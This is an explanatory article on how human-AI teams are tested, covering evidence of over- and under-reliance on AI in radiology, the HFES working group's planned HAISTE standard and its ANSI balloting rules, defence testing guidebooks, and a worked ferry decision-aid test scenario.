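# Testing human-AI teams: how working groups write the principles, what they cover, and why shared requirements are hard to reach

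## Why people and AI systems are tested together

When a person works with an AI system, the outcome depends on both of them and on how each responds to the other. A radiologist may overrule a correct alert or accept a false one. A driver may let software steer on a road it cannot handle. Engineers and psychologists therefore measure the performance of people and AI systems together, as well as testing the software by itself. The practice has roots in research on automation, much of it in aviation, and is now used in defence, medicine and transport. It has few settled rules. In the 2020s, professional societies, industry coalitions, standards bodies and government offices have convened working groups, which are small bodies of experts or member organisations, to draft shared documents on how such tests should run.

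### What counts as a human-AI team

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) counts a person and a machine as a team only if they pursue the same goal, both affect the current state of the situation, and coordinate their actions. A machine that serves as a tool handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction, and completes only the functions assigned to it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research corporation, prepared the briefing for the US Department of Defense's operational test office, but the briefing does not represent the department's official position.

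Suppose a person and a machine search separate sections of a conflict zone for survivors and exchange no information. They share a goal and both change the situation, but they are not a team, because nobody coordinates the two searches. The briefing contrasts this with a drone that flies over a collapsed building, locates a survivor and alerts a robot on the ground, which pulls the survivor out and brings them to a human medic. Even with an accurate detector on the drone and an excellent medic, the most badly injured person could still reach the medic last. Wojton and colleagues write that knowing the individual members is not enough to predict how the team will perform. They treat this as a premise and cite earlier work for it, but the radiology studies described below are better evidence.

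Supervising automation differs from teaming with it, though the border is blurred. In supervisory control, a term from the 1970s literature on automation, the human sets the overall goals, monitors the system and steps in when something looks abnormal. In a team, the machine may also take the initiative by directing communications, giving itself tasks or, in effect, giving tasks to the person. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which convene expert panels to advise the US government, nevertheless counts a human supervising an AI aide as one kind of human-AI team. The report does require team members to be interdependent, which excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map because the soldier relies on them but none of them has a role that depends on what the soldier does.

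The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "team". He argues that talk of teammates will mislead users about what the software can do, and prefers names such as "supertools" or "active appliances" because they make it clear that the human stays in control. The committee conceded that the AI systems of its day were far from being good teammates. It kept the word because the comparison shows what designers should aim for, and it denied that the word gives a machine equal authority or responsibility. Testers can avoid this dispute by speaking of a joint human-AI system, meaning the people, the AI and the interface between them, whether or not they meet the three conditions.

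### A good model and a skilled reader can make a poor pair

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI product that helps radiologists find blood clots in lung scans across a large academic health system. The software examines each scan as it enters the queue. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and displays a bright orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise the scan keeps its place. The radiologist makes the diagnosis. By the three conditions, the software is closer to a tool than to a teammate, although by reordering the queue it also determines what the radiologist does next.

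A human-AI team can perform badly through over-reliance, where the person accepts the AI's output when it is wrong, or under-reliance, where the person rejects it when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment on over-reliance by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

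These figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic, because the experimenters invented the suggestions, the error rate was far above that of products in clinical use, and the answers did not affect any patient's care. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a real product. Nine radiologists read twenty brain scans with and without it, at least four weeks apart, and half of the cases contained a false alarm. The false alarms made the readers as a group more inclined to suspect an aneurysm and affected the follow-up that inexperienced readers recommended. A study of nine readers is weak evidence, but it suggests that real products can also mislead radiologists.

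A missing alert can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a normal day's work, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

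There is also evidence that people can rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own opinions. A person and an AI that look at the same image share much of their evidence, so a radiologist who treats their agreement as independent confirmation becomes more confident than the image warrants.

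Outside the laboratory it can be hard to tell which error is happening. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the researchers say the data fit both explanations. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Those who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI on 91% of flagged clots. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered over very few alerts and among those who hovered over nearly half, apparently because the first group ignored the alerts and the second checked them. A tester who recorded only agreement rates could not tell these two groups apart.

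Pairing people with AI can also improve results. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, also covered in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. But a person and an AI system that each perform well alone may not achieve such gains together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

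A team's results depend on how the work is divided between the person and the AI, as well as on the people involved. Singh (2025) compared several ways of dividing the classification of possible improvised bombs between a person and an AI. Changing only the human's role changed the results significantly, while the AI's technical performance stayed constant. A test of the AI alone would have given every arrangement the same score.

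### What test and evaluation means

Testing a system means running it under chosen conditions, and evaluating it means judging from the results whether it is good enough for its purpose. To test the mammography reader, forty radiologists might read two hundred scans with the AI. Evaluators would then decide whether the radiologists missed few enough cancers for a screening programme. To decide this, they need an acceptance threshold, the level of measured performance below which the system fails, and some idea of who will use the system and where.

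The US military divides testing into developmental and operational testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing runs throughout the purchase of a system, helps engineers with the design and checks the product against its technical specifications and contract. Operational testing concerns tactics and operating concepts. Title 10 of the US Code defines it as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". Operational tests must therefore already include people, but a component can pass developmental testing without anyone using it for its purpose.

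### From principle to binding rule

Documents about testing differ in how binding they are. A principle states an aim and leaves the method open, for example that testers should measure the team as well as its members. A best practice is a method that a group recommends but nobody has to follow. One could be to have the same readers judge the same cases with and without the AI, weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Guidance is advice that an authority issues. It is seldom mandatory, but people who need the authority's approval have a reason to follow it. For example, DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, describes testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust as critical to avoiding costly rework. Calibrated trust means relying on the AI to a degree that matches how well it performs in the situation.

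A document must go through a process with published rules on participation, balance, voting and objections before it can be called a consensus standard. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations to run this process, including the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional society for people who study how humans work with machines. HFES's *Procedures for Canvass* (2024) sets out how the society gathers evidence of consensus. Anyone directly and materially affected by a standard may take part, no single interest may dominate, and the society must seek a balance among interests. In a standard, "shall" marks what a user must do to claim conformity, and "should" marks advice. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

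The US Department of Defense issued a manual, effective 9 December 2024, that assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024). It is binding on the department's own testing but not on hospitals or carmakers.

A document can move from one level to the next. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has planned this process for AI testing. It takes public comments on a "zero draft", publishes the result and then submits it to a private standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. Each step requires more precision. People can agree on a principle without agreeing on what would count as breaking it, but a requirement is useless unless testers can tell whether a product meets it.

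### Where the concern came from

Worry about how people perform alongside machines is much older than current AI. The National Academies committee on teaming summed up some forty years of research on automation in five problems:

- Operators misunderstand what the automation is doing, because even people with long experience of it often do not fully know how it works.
- Automation that works well leaves people bored or busy with something else, and then sudden spikes of work overstretch them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983.
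- People who oversee a system are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and slower to understand it than people who do the task by hand. The usual name is the out-of-the-loop problem.
- When an automated adviser is wrong, the people it advises become more likely to make the same error. Experiments had shown this by 1994, long before the mammography study.
- Skills fade when people stop using them, so the person who must take over is out of practice.

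A test of the software alone detects none of these problems. Testing methods changed slowly, and by 2021 people in American defence were complaining about it publicly. On 28 January 2021 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a University of Maryland centre that works for the DoD, held a workshop on the operational testing of AI. Its report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, records that participants saw neglect of the human element as the greatest challenge in developing such systems. They said testing concentrated on the technology and considered interaction with people only as "usability", and even then as an afterthought.

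The report recommends moving from a "test mindset", which checks a system against its functional requirements, to a "readiness mindset", which evaluates human and machine as one system in the setting where they will work. Several of its nine recommendations concern how to test. Testers should measure what matters for the mission, not just what is easy to measure, such as an algorithm's speed. The context of the test should match the context of use, and testing should continue as long as the system keeps changing.

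An ARLIS report describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried more than once to automate the planning of air operations, but the programme meant to use the tools never adopted them. According to the report, one of the chief reasons was that operators neither understood nor trusted the plans, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. The whole report is expert opinion from a one-day meeting. It lists qualities to measure, such as flexibility and utility, but notes that stakeholders had not agreed on them or clearly defined them. In April 2021 Wojton and colleagues wrote that human-machine teams had "never undergone test and evaluation".

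The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies to examine the research base for putting AI alongside military personnel. An eleven-member committee started in May 2021 on a nine-month schedule and reviewed the literature on automation, trust, teamwork and measurement. In the testing chapter of its 2022 report, the committee found "limited research and guidance" for analysing, designing and evaluating human-AI teams so that they keep working under difficult conditions at the limits of the AI's abilities. It also found that developers often skipped established methods for fitting a system to its users and seldom studied the setting in which people would use it.

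The committee's example was a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only in the field. The people who studied the failure noted that nothing required developers to evaluate AI in real-world conditions.

The committee also found that researchers had produced many competing measures of trust in an AI and of people's understanding of it, but nobody had established which were reliable. Methods for measuring how a team copes with the unexpected were at an early stage. The military usually runs developmental tests and then operational tests. This sequence suited software that behaves the same way every time, but the committee judged that it would not work for AI that engineers update constantly, because a small change can alter how people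 must work with the system. It wanted tests with users before each update.

Little of this had changed when the current drafting efforts began. In 2023 a separate National Academies study of Air Force testing still listed human-AI teaming among the areas where practice fell short. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a June 2024 workshop at which Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind reported, from a review of current practice, that most evaluations examined models in isolation. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed to a shortage of data on how people actually use chatbots, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University to the cost of more complex assessments. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) describes the standard proposed by the working group on Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). When the group formed in October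 2024, it could draw on decades of research into how people fail when working with machines, but it had no common set of measures to adopt.

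## How a working group writes a testing standard

When HFES announced the HAISTE project on 4 August 2025, the working group was ten months old and had twelve members. They came from the Department of Defense, industry and universities, and some were international. Together they had experience developing and testing human-AI systems for the military, aviation, shipping, road transport, rail and what the society called general applications. The list did not include health care, although much of the best evidence on how people and AI perform together comes from hospitals.

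The group's first task was to agree on an outline and a general approach. A development group will then use the outline to write the standard and take it through the process that ANSI prescribes. The August announcement also recruited voters. The society decides on standards through a canvass, a ballot among organisations and individuals with a direct stake in the result. Companies, government agencies, other standards developers and private individuals had until 4 September 2025 to volunteer by filling in a form, although the standard had not yet been written. The society can still add people to the list and may ask ANSI to advertise the canvass when it opens.

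### What the standard would cover

HFES wants the standard to protect people who perform tasks with an AI system, people who rely on its output, and people who are merely affected by its behaviour. These would include an air traffic controller and a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car. The scope covers AI that uses hand-written rules, machine learning or both, whether it does all or part of a task. It includes high-risk and low-risk uses, at work and elsewhere, as well as deliberate misinformation and fraud.

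HFES excluded verification and validation of the AI system alone, software security, legal compliance and privacy. It also excluded wider ethical questions, such as how AI affects employment.

A working group has good reason to leave out tests of the AI alone, since others are writing them. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adapt an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) place the research gap at a later step, where an organisation fits the AI into people's work. They assign the earlier steps, such as new machine-learning techniques and alignment, to AI companies and computer scientists, who already work on them.

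Security is harder to separate from joint performance. If an attacker feeds false positions to a ship's navigation software, the break-in is a security failure, but whether the officer on watch notices the error is the kind of question HAISTE exists to answer. Because fraud is in scope and security is not, the drafters will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

The planned document has ten parts. It starts with definitions, a risk framework, a classification of human-AI errors, and a part on operational design domains, the sets of conditions in which systems are meant to work. Another part spreads testing over the life of a system, following the nine Human Readiness Levels in the society's 2021 standard. Others will cover how to set requirements for human use, how to build testbeds and scenarios, and which methods and metrics to use. The last two parts, on training and design guidelines,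 go beyond testing.

Acceptance thresholds do not appear in any of the ten headings. If the text follows the headings, a tester could learn how to measure the time drivers need to take back control, but the buyer or regulator would still have to decide what time is acceptable.

This fits HFES's description of the document as an "industry guidance standard", a phrase HFES does not define in its proposal. It probably means that most clauses will be recommendations, worded with "should", and few will be requirements, worded with "shall". A company could then skip a recommended test and still claim conformity. That would be awkward for certification bodies, which HFES names among the intended readers, because they need requirements that a product can fail.

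Other American standards on AI do support certification. The Healthcare Standards Institute, which ANSI also accredits, offers certification to its standard on how health care organisations govern AI, approved on 17 December 2025. That standard covers board oversight and the accountability of chief executives, and an auditor can check much of this from documents and interviews. But people have to agree on an experiment before anyone can certify that a tired operator will notice a wrong answer.

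### How the society puts a draft to the vote

The formal process starts with a notice in ANSI's weekly bulletin, in which the developer states why the project is needed and whom it will affect. In ANSI's *Standards Action* (2025) of 1 August, for instance, the standards developer ASTM gave notice of a standard on fire safety in tunnels for self-driving passenger vehicles. ASTM said that such tunnels in Las Vegas and other cities differ greatly from conventional ones and existing codes leave a gap that could endanger firefighters and the public. That issue had no notice from HFES, which announced HAISTE three days later.

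Readers have 30 days to comment on a notice. If someone claims in writing that the project duplicates or conflicts with an existing American standard, HFES must hold a meeting of the affected groups within 90 days of the comment deadline. HFES cannot release a draft for public review until the groups have met, unless it can show that it tried in good faith to arrange the meeting. The groups do not have to agree, and the outcome binds HFES only if it consents.

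The society then draws up the list of voters by asking candidates in writing whether they want to take part and which interest they represent. They have at least 30 days to reply. They need not belong to the society, and it may not impose undue financial barriers on them. Its interest categories are manufacturers, distributors, engineering firms, designers and specifiers, and customers. Its examples of manufactured products include keyboards, monitors, tables and chairs, in keeping with its best-known standard, which covers computer workstations. Testers, researchers and certification bodies, three of the four audiences for HAISTE, have no category of their own, although the society can add categories.

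No single category should hold a majority of the votes. For a safety-related standard, the limit is one-third. HFES has not said which limit will apply to HAISTE, but its emphasis on high-risk applications suggests the lower one. Both limits are recommendations, because the procedures express them with "should". If the list is out of balance, the society only has to look for more people from the missing groups.

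Voters have 45 days to approve the draft, approve it with comments, object with written reasons, or abstain. The draft passes only if it is approved by a majority of everyone on the voting list and by at least two-thirds of those who voted, not counting abstentions. People who never reply stay on the list, so their silence counts against the draft under the majority requirement but doesn't affect the two-thirds requirement.

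Take an invented list of 30 voters. The first condition requires at least 16 approvals.

| Ballot | Approve | Object with reasons | Abstain | No reply | Share of the whole list | Share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 14 of 30 (47%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | Fails |
| B | 17 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 17 of 30 (57%) | 17 of 26 (65%) | Fails |
| C | 18 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 26 (69%) | Passes |

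Ballot A fails because too few people reply, although hardly anyone opposes the draft. Ballot B fails by one vote because too many people object. Ballot C is the same as ballot B except that one objector has changed sides, and it passes. The society does not count an objection towards the thresholds unless it comes with written reasons. If one of the nine objectors in ballot B had given no reasons, 17 of the 25 counted votes (68%) would have been in favour, and the draft would have passed.

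In this example, a category at the one-third limit cannot block a standard alone, but it can if one other voter abstains. Suppose that ten of the 30 voters are AI developers and all ten object. If the other 20 approve, the draft has exactly two-thirds and passes. If one of those 20 abstains, it has 19 of 29, just under 66%, and fails. Without the stricter one-third limit, a category could hold 15 of the 30 votes and block any draft, though it could not pass one, because 15 is not a majority.

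### Objections, and the difference between "should" and "shall"

Even when a vote passes, HFES must try to resolve every objection, including those the public sends in during a separate review, and must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. It reports unresolved objections to all the voters, who may then change their votes. An objector who believes that HFES broke its procedures can appeal to a panel of three people with no stake in the dispute, but must prove that the breach caused harm.

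Resolving an objection often means changing the text. For example, a draft clause might say "testers shall include scenarios in which the AI is wrong". If a developer objects that realistic errors are too hard to produce for its product, the drafters may offer to replace "shall" with "should". That would satisfy the developer, but it would also let a company claim conformity after testing its product only with correct answers, which the people who approved the first version never agreed to.

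The rules therefore treat a switch between the two words, in either direction, as a substantive change, along with adding, deleting or revising a requirement or making compliance with another standard mandatory. After any such change, the society has to ballot the whole list again for another 45 days and hold another public review. The review lasts 30 days if the changes fill fewer than five pages of ANSI's bulletin, and usually 45 if they are longer. The ballot and review can run at the same time, but even a one-word compromise adds more than six weeks. Drafters therefore have good reason to settle their verbs before the first ballot. Some may be tempted to write "should" from the start, since fewer people are likely to object to a recommendation.

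ANSI's Board of Standards Review makes the final decision. It mostly checks whether the society followed procedure by giving notice, reaching consensus, trying to resolve objections and dealing with any conflict with other standards. It must also refuse a standard that is unfair, contrary to the public interest or unsuitable for national use. The board does not rerun experiments or check whether a recommended measure of trust predicts anything, so the standard's technical quality depends on the drafters and voters.

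An approved standard lapses after five years unless the society revises it, reaffirms it, or obtains an extension. No extension is possible after ten years. The society does not interpret its standards, and although its staff answer questions, their answers are not official. A developer and a tester who disagree about whether a scenario counts as off-normal will have to settle it themselves or wait for the next revision.

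### Where the project stands

HFES had finished its survey of possible voters by September 2025. In December 2025 the project page still said that HFES "proposes to develop" the standard. In May 2026 the society's page of technical standards listed its two existing standards but no HAISTE draft, and in July 2026 the only HAISTE item on the HFES news list was the announcement from August 2025. So 21 months after the group formed, the society had published neither a draft nor a date for a ballot. The drafters may be further along than the website shows. The society could also abandon the project without asking the voters, though it would have to notify ANSI, and its news list had no mention of that either.

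The society's two earlier standards are poor guides to how long this should take, because their timelines differ so much. Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, led the writing of the Human Readiness Level standard. In slides for the society's 64th annual meeting, See reported that a committee of a chair and ten members started work in September 2020 and was expected to finish in August 2021. ANSI approved the standard in September 2021. The current edition of the workstation standard dates from 2007, and *HFES' Role in Setting Ergonomics Standards* (Fox, 2025) describes it as still in revision. ANSI no longer maintains that edition as an American National Standard.

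The nine-step scale from See's committee mirrors the technology readiness levels that engineers already used, so the committee had a structure from the beginning. The HAISTE group lacks that advantage. It has to choose among measures of trust and understanding that, as the National Academies committee found in 2022, nobody had shown to be reliable, so a year would have been fast for this work.

ISO/IEC is also working on two related documents. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for human-machine teaming* sets out terms, technical characteristics and design principles, and a draft is under committee review. ISO/IEC registered a newer project, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, on 17 June 2026. Neither is a testing standard, so HAISTE would still be useful. But if the international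 framework appears first, the American drafters will have to adopt its definitions or explain why theirs differ.

### Agreement without a ballot

A government office can skip most of this process. It can publish what its own testers agree on as guidance, as the Pentagon did with its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. The office doesn't have to balance a list of voters or hold a 45-day ballot, so it sets its own timetable and can revise the text when the technology changes. The participants are mainly people who already test for the department, and the guidance influences only people who need the department's approval.

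Some offices also invite outsiders to comment. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) Uplift is what people gain from using an AI system, so measuring it means testing people and AI together. Commenters can persuade NIST, but they don't get a vote. NIST takes a more modest role in consensus standards. In a plan for American work on AI standards, it describes the federal government as one participant among many in a system that the private sector leads.

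Experts from rival countries have also reached agreement through unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track 2" dialogues. In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts in one such dialogue completed a white paper with 22 practices for testing military AI. The text took nearly two years of discussion and revision, according to the summary in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. Earlier meetings had brought together academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and elsewhere, with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law.

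The 22 practices are not binding. In CNAS's summary, only the first contains "must", in stating that tests must include data from conditions as close as possible to those in which the system will operate. Almost all the others use "should". Several go beyond testing technique. The experts want test plans to identify catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control, and states to publish parts of their testing methods. They also ask governments to consider which practices could become legally or politically binding, so they evidently saw the paper as a first step.

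Only one of the practices explicitly concerns the people who work with the AI. It recommends that testers consider human-system integration, human-machine teaming or both as an integral part of test design. It specifies no method or measure, so a ministry could claim to have followed it after interviewing two operators. The loose wording probably made agreement possible between experts from countries that do not share their test data. Getting Chinese and American experts to endorse the idea is still an achievement, but the recommendation gives testers little guidance.

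In the same year, a panel on military AI concluded more firmly that testing for responsible use must include the effect of the human, because people influence essentially every AI-enabled system (*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, 2024). The panel also concluded that traditional methods for testing with users need adapting to systems that require continuous monitoring. These conclusions have no legal force, even where the report uses the word "must". Still, groups with different members keep arriving at the same principle, which suggests that agreeing on it is not the main difficulty.

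### What small groups do well, and whom they leave out

Small groups are better at drafting because a dozen people who have run tests can argue about a definition until it works, and one editor can keep the terms consistent. See's committee of eleven finished a 116-page standard in about a year. Sixty organisations on a canvass list could not have written it together, though they could have reviewed the draft and found mistakes.

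The drawback is that the drafters write from the situations they know. Apart from its general expertise, the HAISTE group's fields are the military and four kinds of transport. In these fields, a trained operator controls or supervises a machine in real time, and the dangerous moment often comes when the automation fails and the operator has to take over. People from these fields are well placed to write about scenarios, simulators and off-normal situations.

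In radiology, by contrast, the harm comes from small shifts in judgement over thousands of cases, and a simulator test with a few dramatic failures would miss most of it. The scope also includes fraud and non-occupational settings, which differ even more. Someone at home who is tricked by a cloned voice into sending money has had no training and no part in operating the system. The drafters with general expertise may cover some of these cases, but HFES has not said how many of them there are.

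The canvass is supposed to correct such gaps, and to some extent it can. Hospitals can join the list, and anyone can comment during the public review. But this happens after the outline has fixed what the standard is about, and an objector has to supply written reasons and, if possible, a better text. Even if taking part is free, a small patients' group may not have anyone with the time to do that. The call for voters was also open for only a month, in August, on the website of a society that many hospital managers have probably never heard of.

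AI developers may have the opposite worry, because HFES, the society that runs the vote, also takes positions on AI policy. In a 2025 submission to the US government, it urged that developers tell users about any known limits on where an AI system applies. That is a reasonable position for experts on human error, and the rules against dominance give companies some protection. Still, the organisation that convenes the drafters and administers the ballot is not neutral about the subject.

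The military dialogue had a different imbalance. It included participants from rival powers, which no American working group could do, but CNAS's list of their backgrounds includes no human factors specialists, and only one of the 22 practices covers the human side of testing. Two cases prove little, and the dialogue also had to deal with weapons and international law, but both texts reflect who took part in writing them.

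HFES could involve more outside groups without much difficulty. Fox describes the society's cooperation agreements with SAE G-45, a standards committee on human-system interaction, and with ASTM on exoskeletons. HFES also runs a Health Care Symposium, so it already knows people who could join the drafting or the canvass. A coalition of health organisations has already convened its own work groups to write testing guides.

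## What a test must cover, and when

For HAISTE, HFES wants testers to consider whether people can work with the AI well enough to reach their goals, whether they notice and handle its errors, and whether its presence changes their performance in unintended ways. The joint system should work in normal situations and in off-normal ones, where the AI fails or meets conditions its developers did not build it for.

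A hypothetical ferry company installs a decision aid on the bridge of its ships. The aid combines radar with the position signals that other vessels broadcast to recommend course changes, and the officer on watch decides whether to follow them. The developers trained the aid on traffic in busy shipping lanes, where nearly every vessel broadcasts its position.

### The three objects of a test

To find out whether officers can reach their goals with the aid, a tester has them make a crossing in a bridge simulator and records whether the ferry arrives on time and keeps a safe distance from other traffic. The aid works correctly throughout, so if the crossing still goes badly, the cause is usually the interface or the division of work. The recommendation may come too late to act on, or the officer may not be able to tell which vessel it concerns.

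The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), or the AI guidebook, lists 13 concepts from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office for testing how a system fits its users. One is whether people understand the system's information during realistic spikes in workload, because a display that is clear to a rested person at a desk may be useless to someone tracking three converging vessels. Another is whether people understand the system well enough to predict what it will do.

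Testing whether officers catch the aid's errors means making it wrong on purpose, without warning them. The tester can replay faulty output, corrupt the input, or set up a situation that makes the model really fail. Replaying faulty output gives the most control over timing, while a real failure is closer to what officers will meet at sea. An officer who follows a bad recommendation into another vessel's path has clearly failed. Under HFES's wording, so has an officer who senses that something is wrong but can't work out what to do in time. The AI guidebook adds a useful check of what people know about the system's limits, though an officer may know that the aid misses small boats and still not look for them.

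Changes in the officers' own performance are the hardest to detect, because they can happen without anything going wrong during the test. The tester compares officers with and without the aid on tasks the aid does not do for them, such as looking out of the window or keeping track of nearby traffic. If every recommendation is correct but the officers look outside half as often, the crossing goes well, but they are less likely to notice a hazard that the aid misses. Some changes take months to appear, so the tester has to return. The Department of Defense warns that people often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, and it suggests evaluating both the system and its users after the system enters service.

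Improving one of these can worsen another. A smoother, more reliable aid makes normal crossings easier but gives officers less reason to check it, so a tester who looks only at normal crossings may prefer the design that does worst when the aid is wrong.

### From requirements to scenarios

A test plan starts with requirements for human use, which state what people must be able to do with the system. "Officers shall remain aware of traffic" is too vague because two testers could watch the same crossing and disagree about whether the officer met it. A better requirement specifies the person, the situation, the action and a limit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025, "the autonomy guidebook") lists vague, subjective and untestable requirements among the main obstacles to testing. The requirements should also state which tasks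 people do and which the software does. The AI guidebook asks programmes to submit this division of tasks for evaluation as part of the argument that the system is safe.

The AI guidebook warns that fixing evaluation criteria too early can hinder machine-learning projects, which usually go through several models before one is good enough. But criteria the developer chooses after seeing the results are worth little. The sensible compromise is to let the criteria change between tests but fix them before each one.

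The next item is the operational design domain, which for the ferry would cover routes, visibility, sea state and kinds of traffic. It should also cover whether one or two officers are on the bridge, how experienced they are, and how long they have been awake. If the domain is vague, developers and users will expect different things from the same system. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle developed for American roads with clear markings, which commanders might later need in the United Kingdom or on unmarked roads.

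The tester then compares the domain with the training data to find where the model was trained on few examples. The AI guidebook suggests prioritizing these regions and edge cases, the rare conditions at the limits of the domain. The comparison requires access to the training data, which testers may not have. Standard contract wording on "data" may not include the data used to train and test a model, and US federal purchasing rules presume that the government will generally not pay for data. A buyer who wants a good test of the finished system therefore has to negotiate for the training data before development begins.

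Listing hazards makes sense only after that. One method in the autonomy guidebook is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision, and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong moment, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they ask why a person or a program would do that.

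Applying this to the ferry reveals cases in which no component breaks. For example, the aid recommends holding course because it has never learned to recognise a wooden boat, and the officer holds course because the aid usually warns of obstacles. The ferry hits the boat even though the aid and the officer both behave as expected.

HFES plans a part on classes of human-AI error but has not published them. For the ferry, a workable list might look like this:

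| Error | On the bridge | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong and the person accepts it | The officer takes a recommended course that crosses another vessel's path | Whether and when the officer departs from the advice |
| The AI is right and the person rejects it | After several false alarms, the officer ignores a real one | Share of correct warnings that officers act on |
| The AI gives no warning and the person misses the danger | The aid does not detect a small boat and the officer is not looking out | Time from the boat's appearance to the officer's first response |
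| The person is right but too slow | The officer sees the boat but loses time working out why the aid disagrees | Time between noticing and acting |
| Each leaves a task to the other | The officer assumes that the aid has alerted the engine room | Tasks that neither carries out |

Each row becomes at least one scenario. Most of the runs should still be ordinary crossings, because officers who meet an error in every run will soon become more suspicious than they would be at sea. The AI guidebook also recommends workload beyond the normal range, within safety limits, and sessions of free play, since some behaviour appears only when people and software interact without a script. It also recommends "representative" users when testers assess training, which excludes engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. The same rule makes sense for the whole test, because the performance of a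 developer's best pilot is a bad guide to how an average one will cope.

### One requirement, from scenario to verdict

The ferry company requires that when the aid fails to detect a small boat ahead, the officer on watch slow down or change course while the boat is at least one nautical mile away. At 18 knots the ferry needs half a nautical mile to turn clear, and the company doubles this for safety.

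The operational design domain includes coastal routes in visibility of two nautical miles or more. Local fishing boats without transmitters are common there, but the training data contained almost none. The aid will therefore work within the company's stated domain but outside the conditions it was trained on. This mismatch is common, and finding it requires reading the documents on the domain and the training data side by side.

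In the simulator, each officer makes an hour-long crossing. Forty minutes in, it is raining lightly and a wooden boat lies still on the ferry's course, its radar echo so faint that it is lost among the echoes from waves. The aid recommends holding course just as a routine radio call comes in. The boat becomes visible from the bridge at two miles, and the ferry covers a mile in 200 seconds, so the officer has 400 seconds before the ferry reaches the boat.

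The company has decided in advance that at least 18 of 20 officers must act in time. On an ordinary crossing, all 20 do well. On the crossing with the wooden boat, 13 act in time, four act too late and three hold course until the simulator stops. The joint system fails, although it would have passed a test made up only of ordinary crossings.

The company cannot tell from the verdict what to fix, so the tester goes through the seven failures. The four late officers saw the boat but waited for the aid to confirm it. This suggests a problem with the display, which could warn that small boats without transmitters may not appear. The other three never looked up during the radio call, which suggests a problem with the division of work. The company could also switch the aid off near fishing grounds. Each remedy needs another test with new officers, because the first 20 now know about the boat.

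The mile in this requirement follows from how the ferry handles, but the 18 out of 20 reflects how much risk the company, its insurer and its regulator will accept. An expert on simulators has no special authority on that. Whether 20 officers are enough, and how they would have done without the aid, are questions about comparison that need separate treatment.

### Nine levels of readiness

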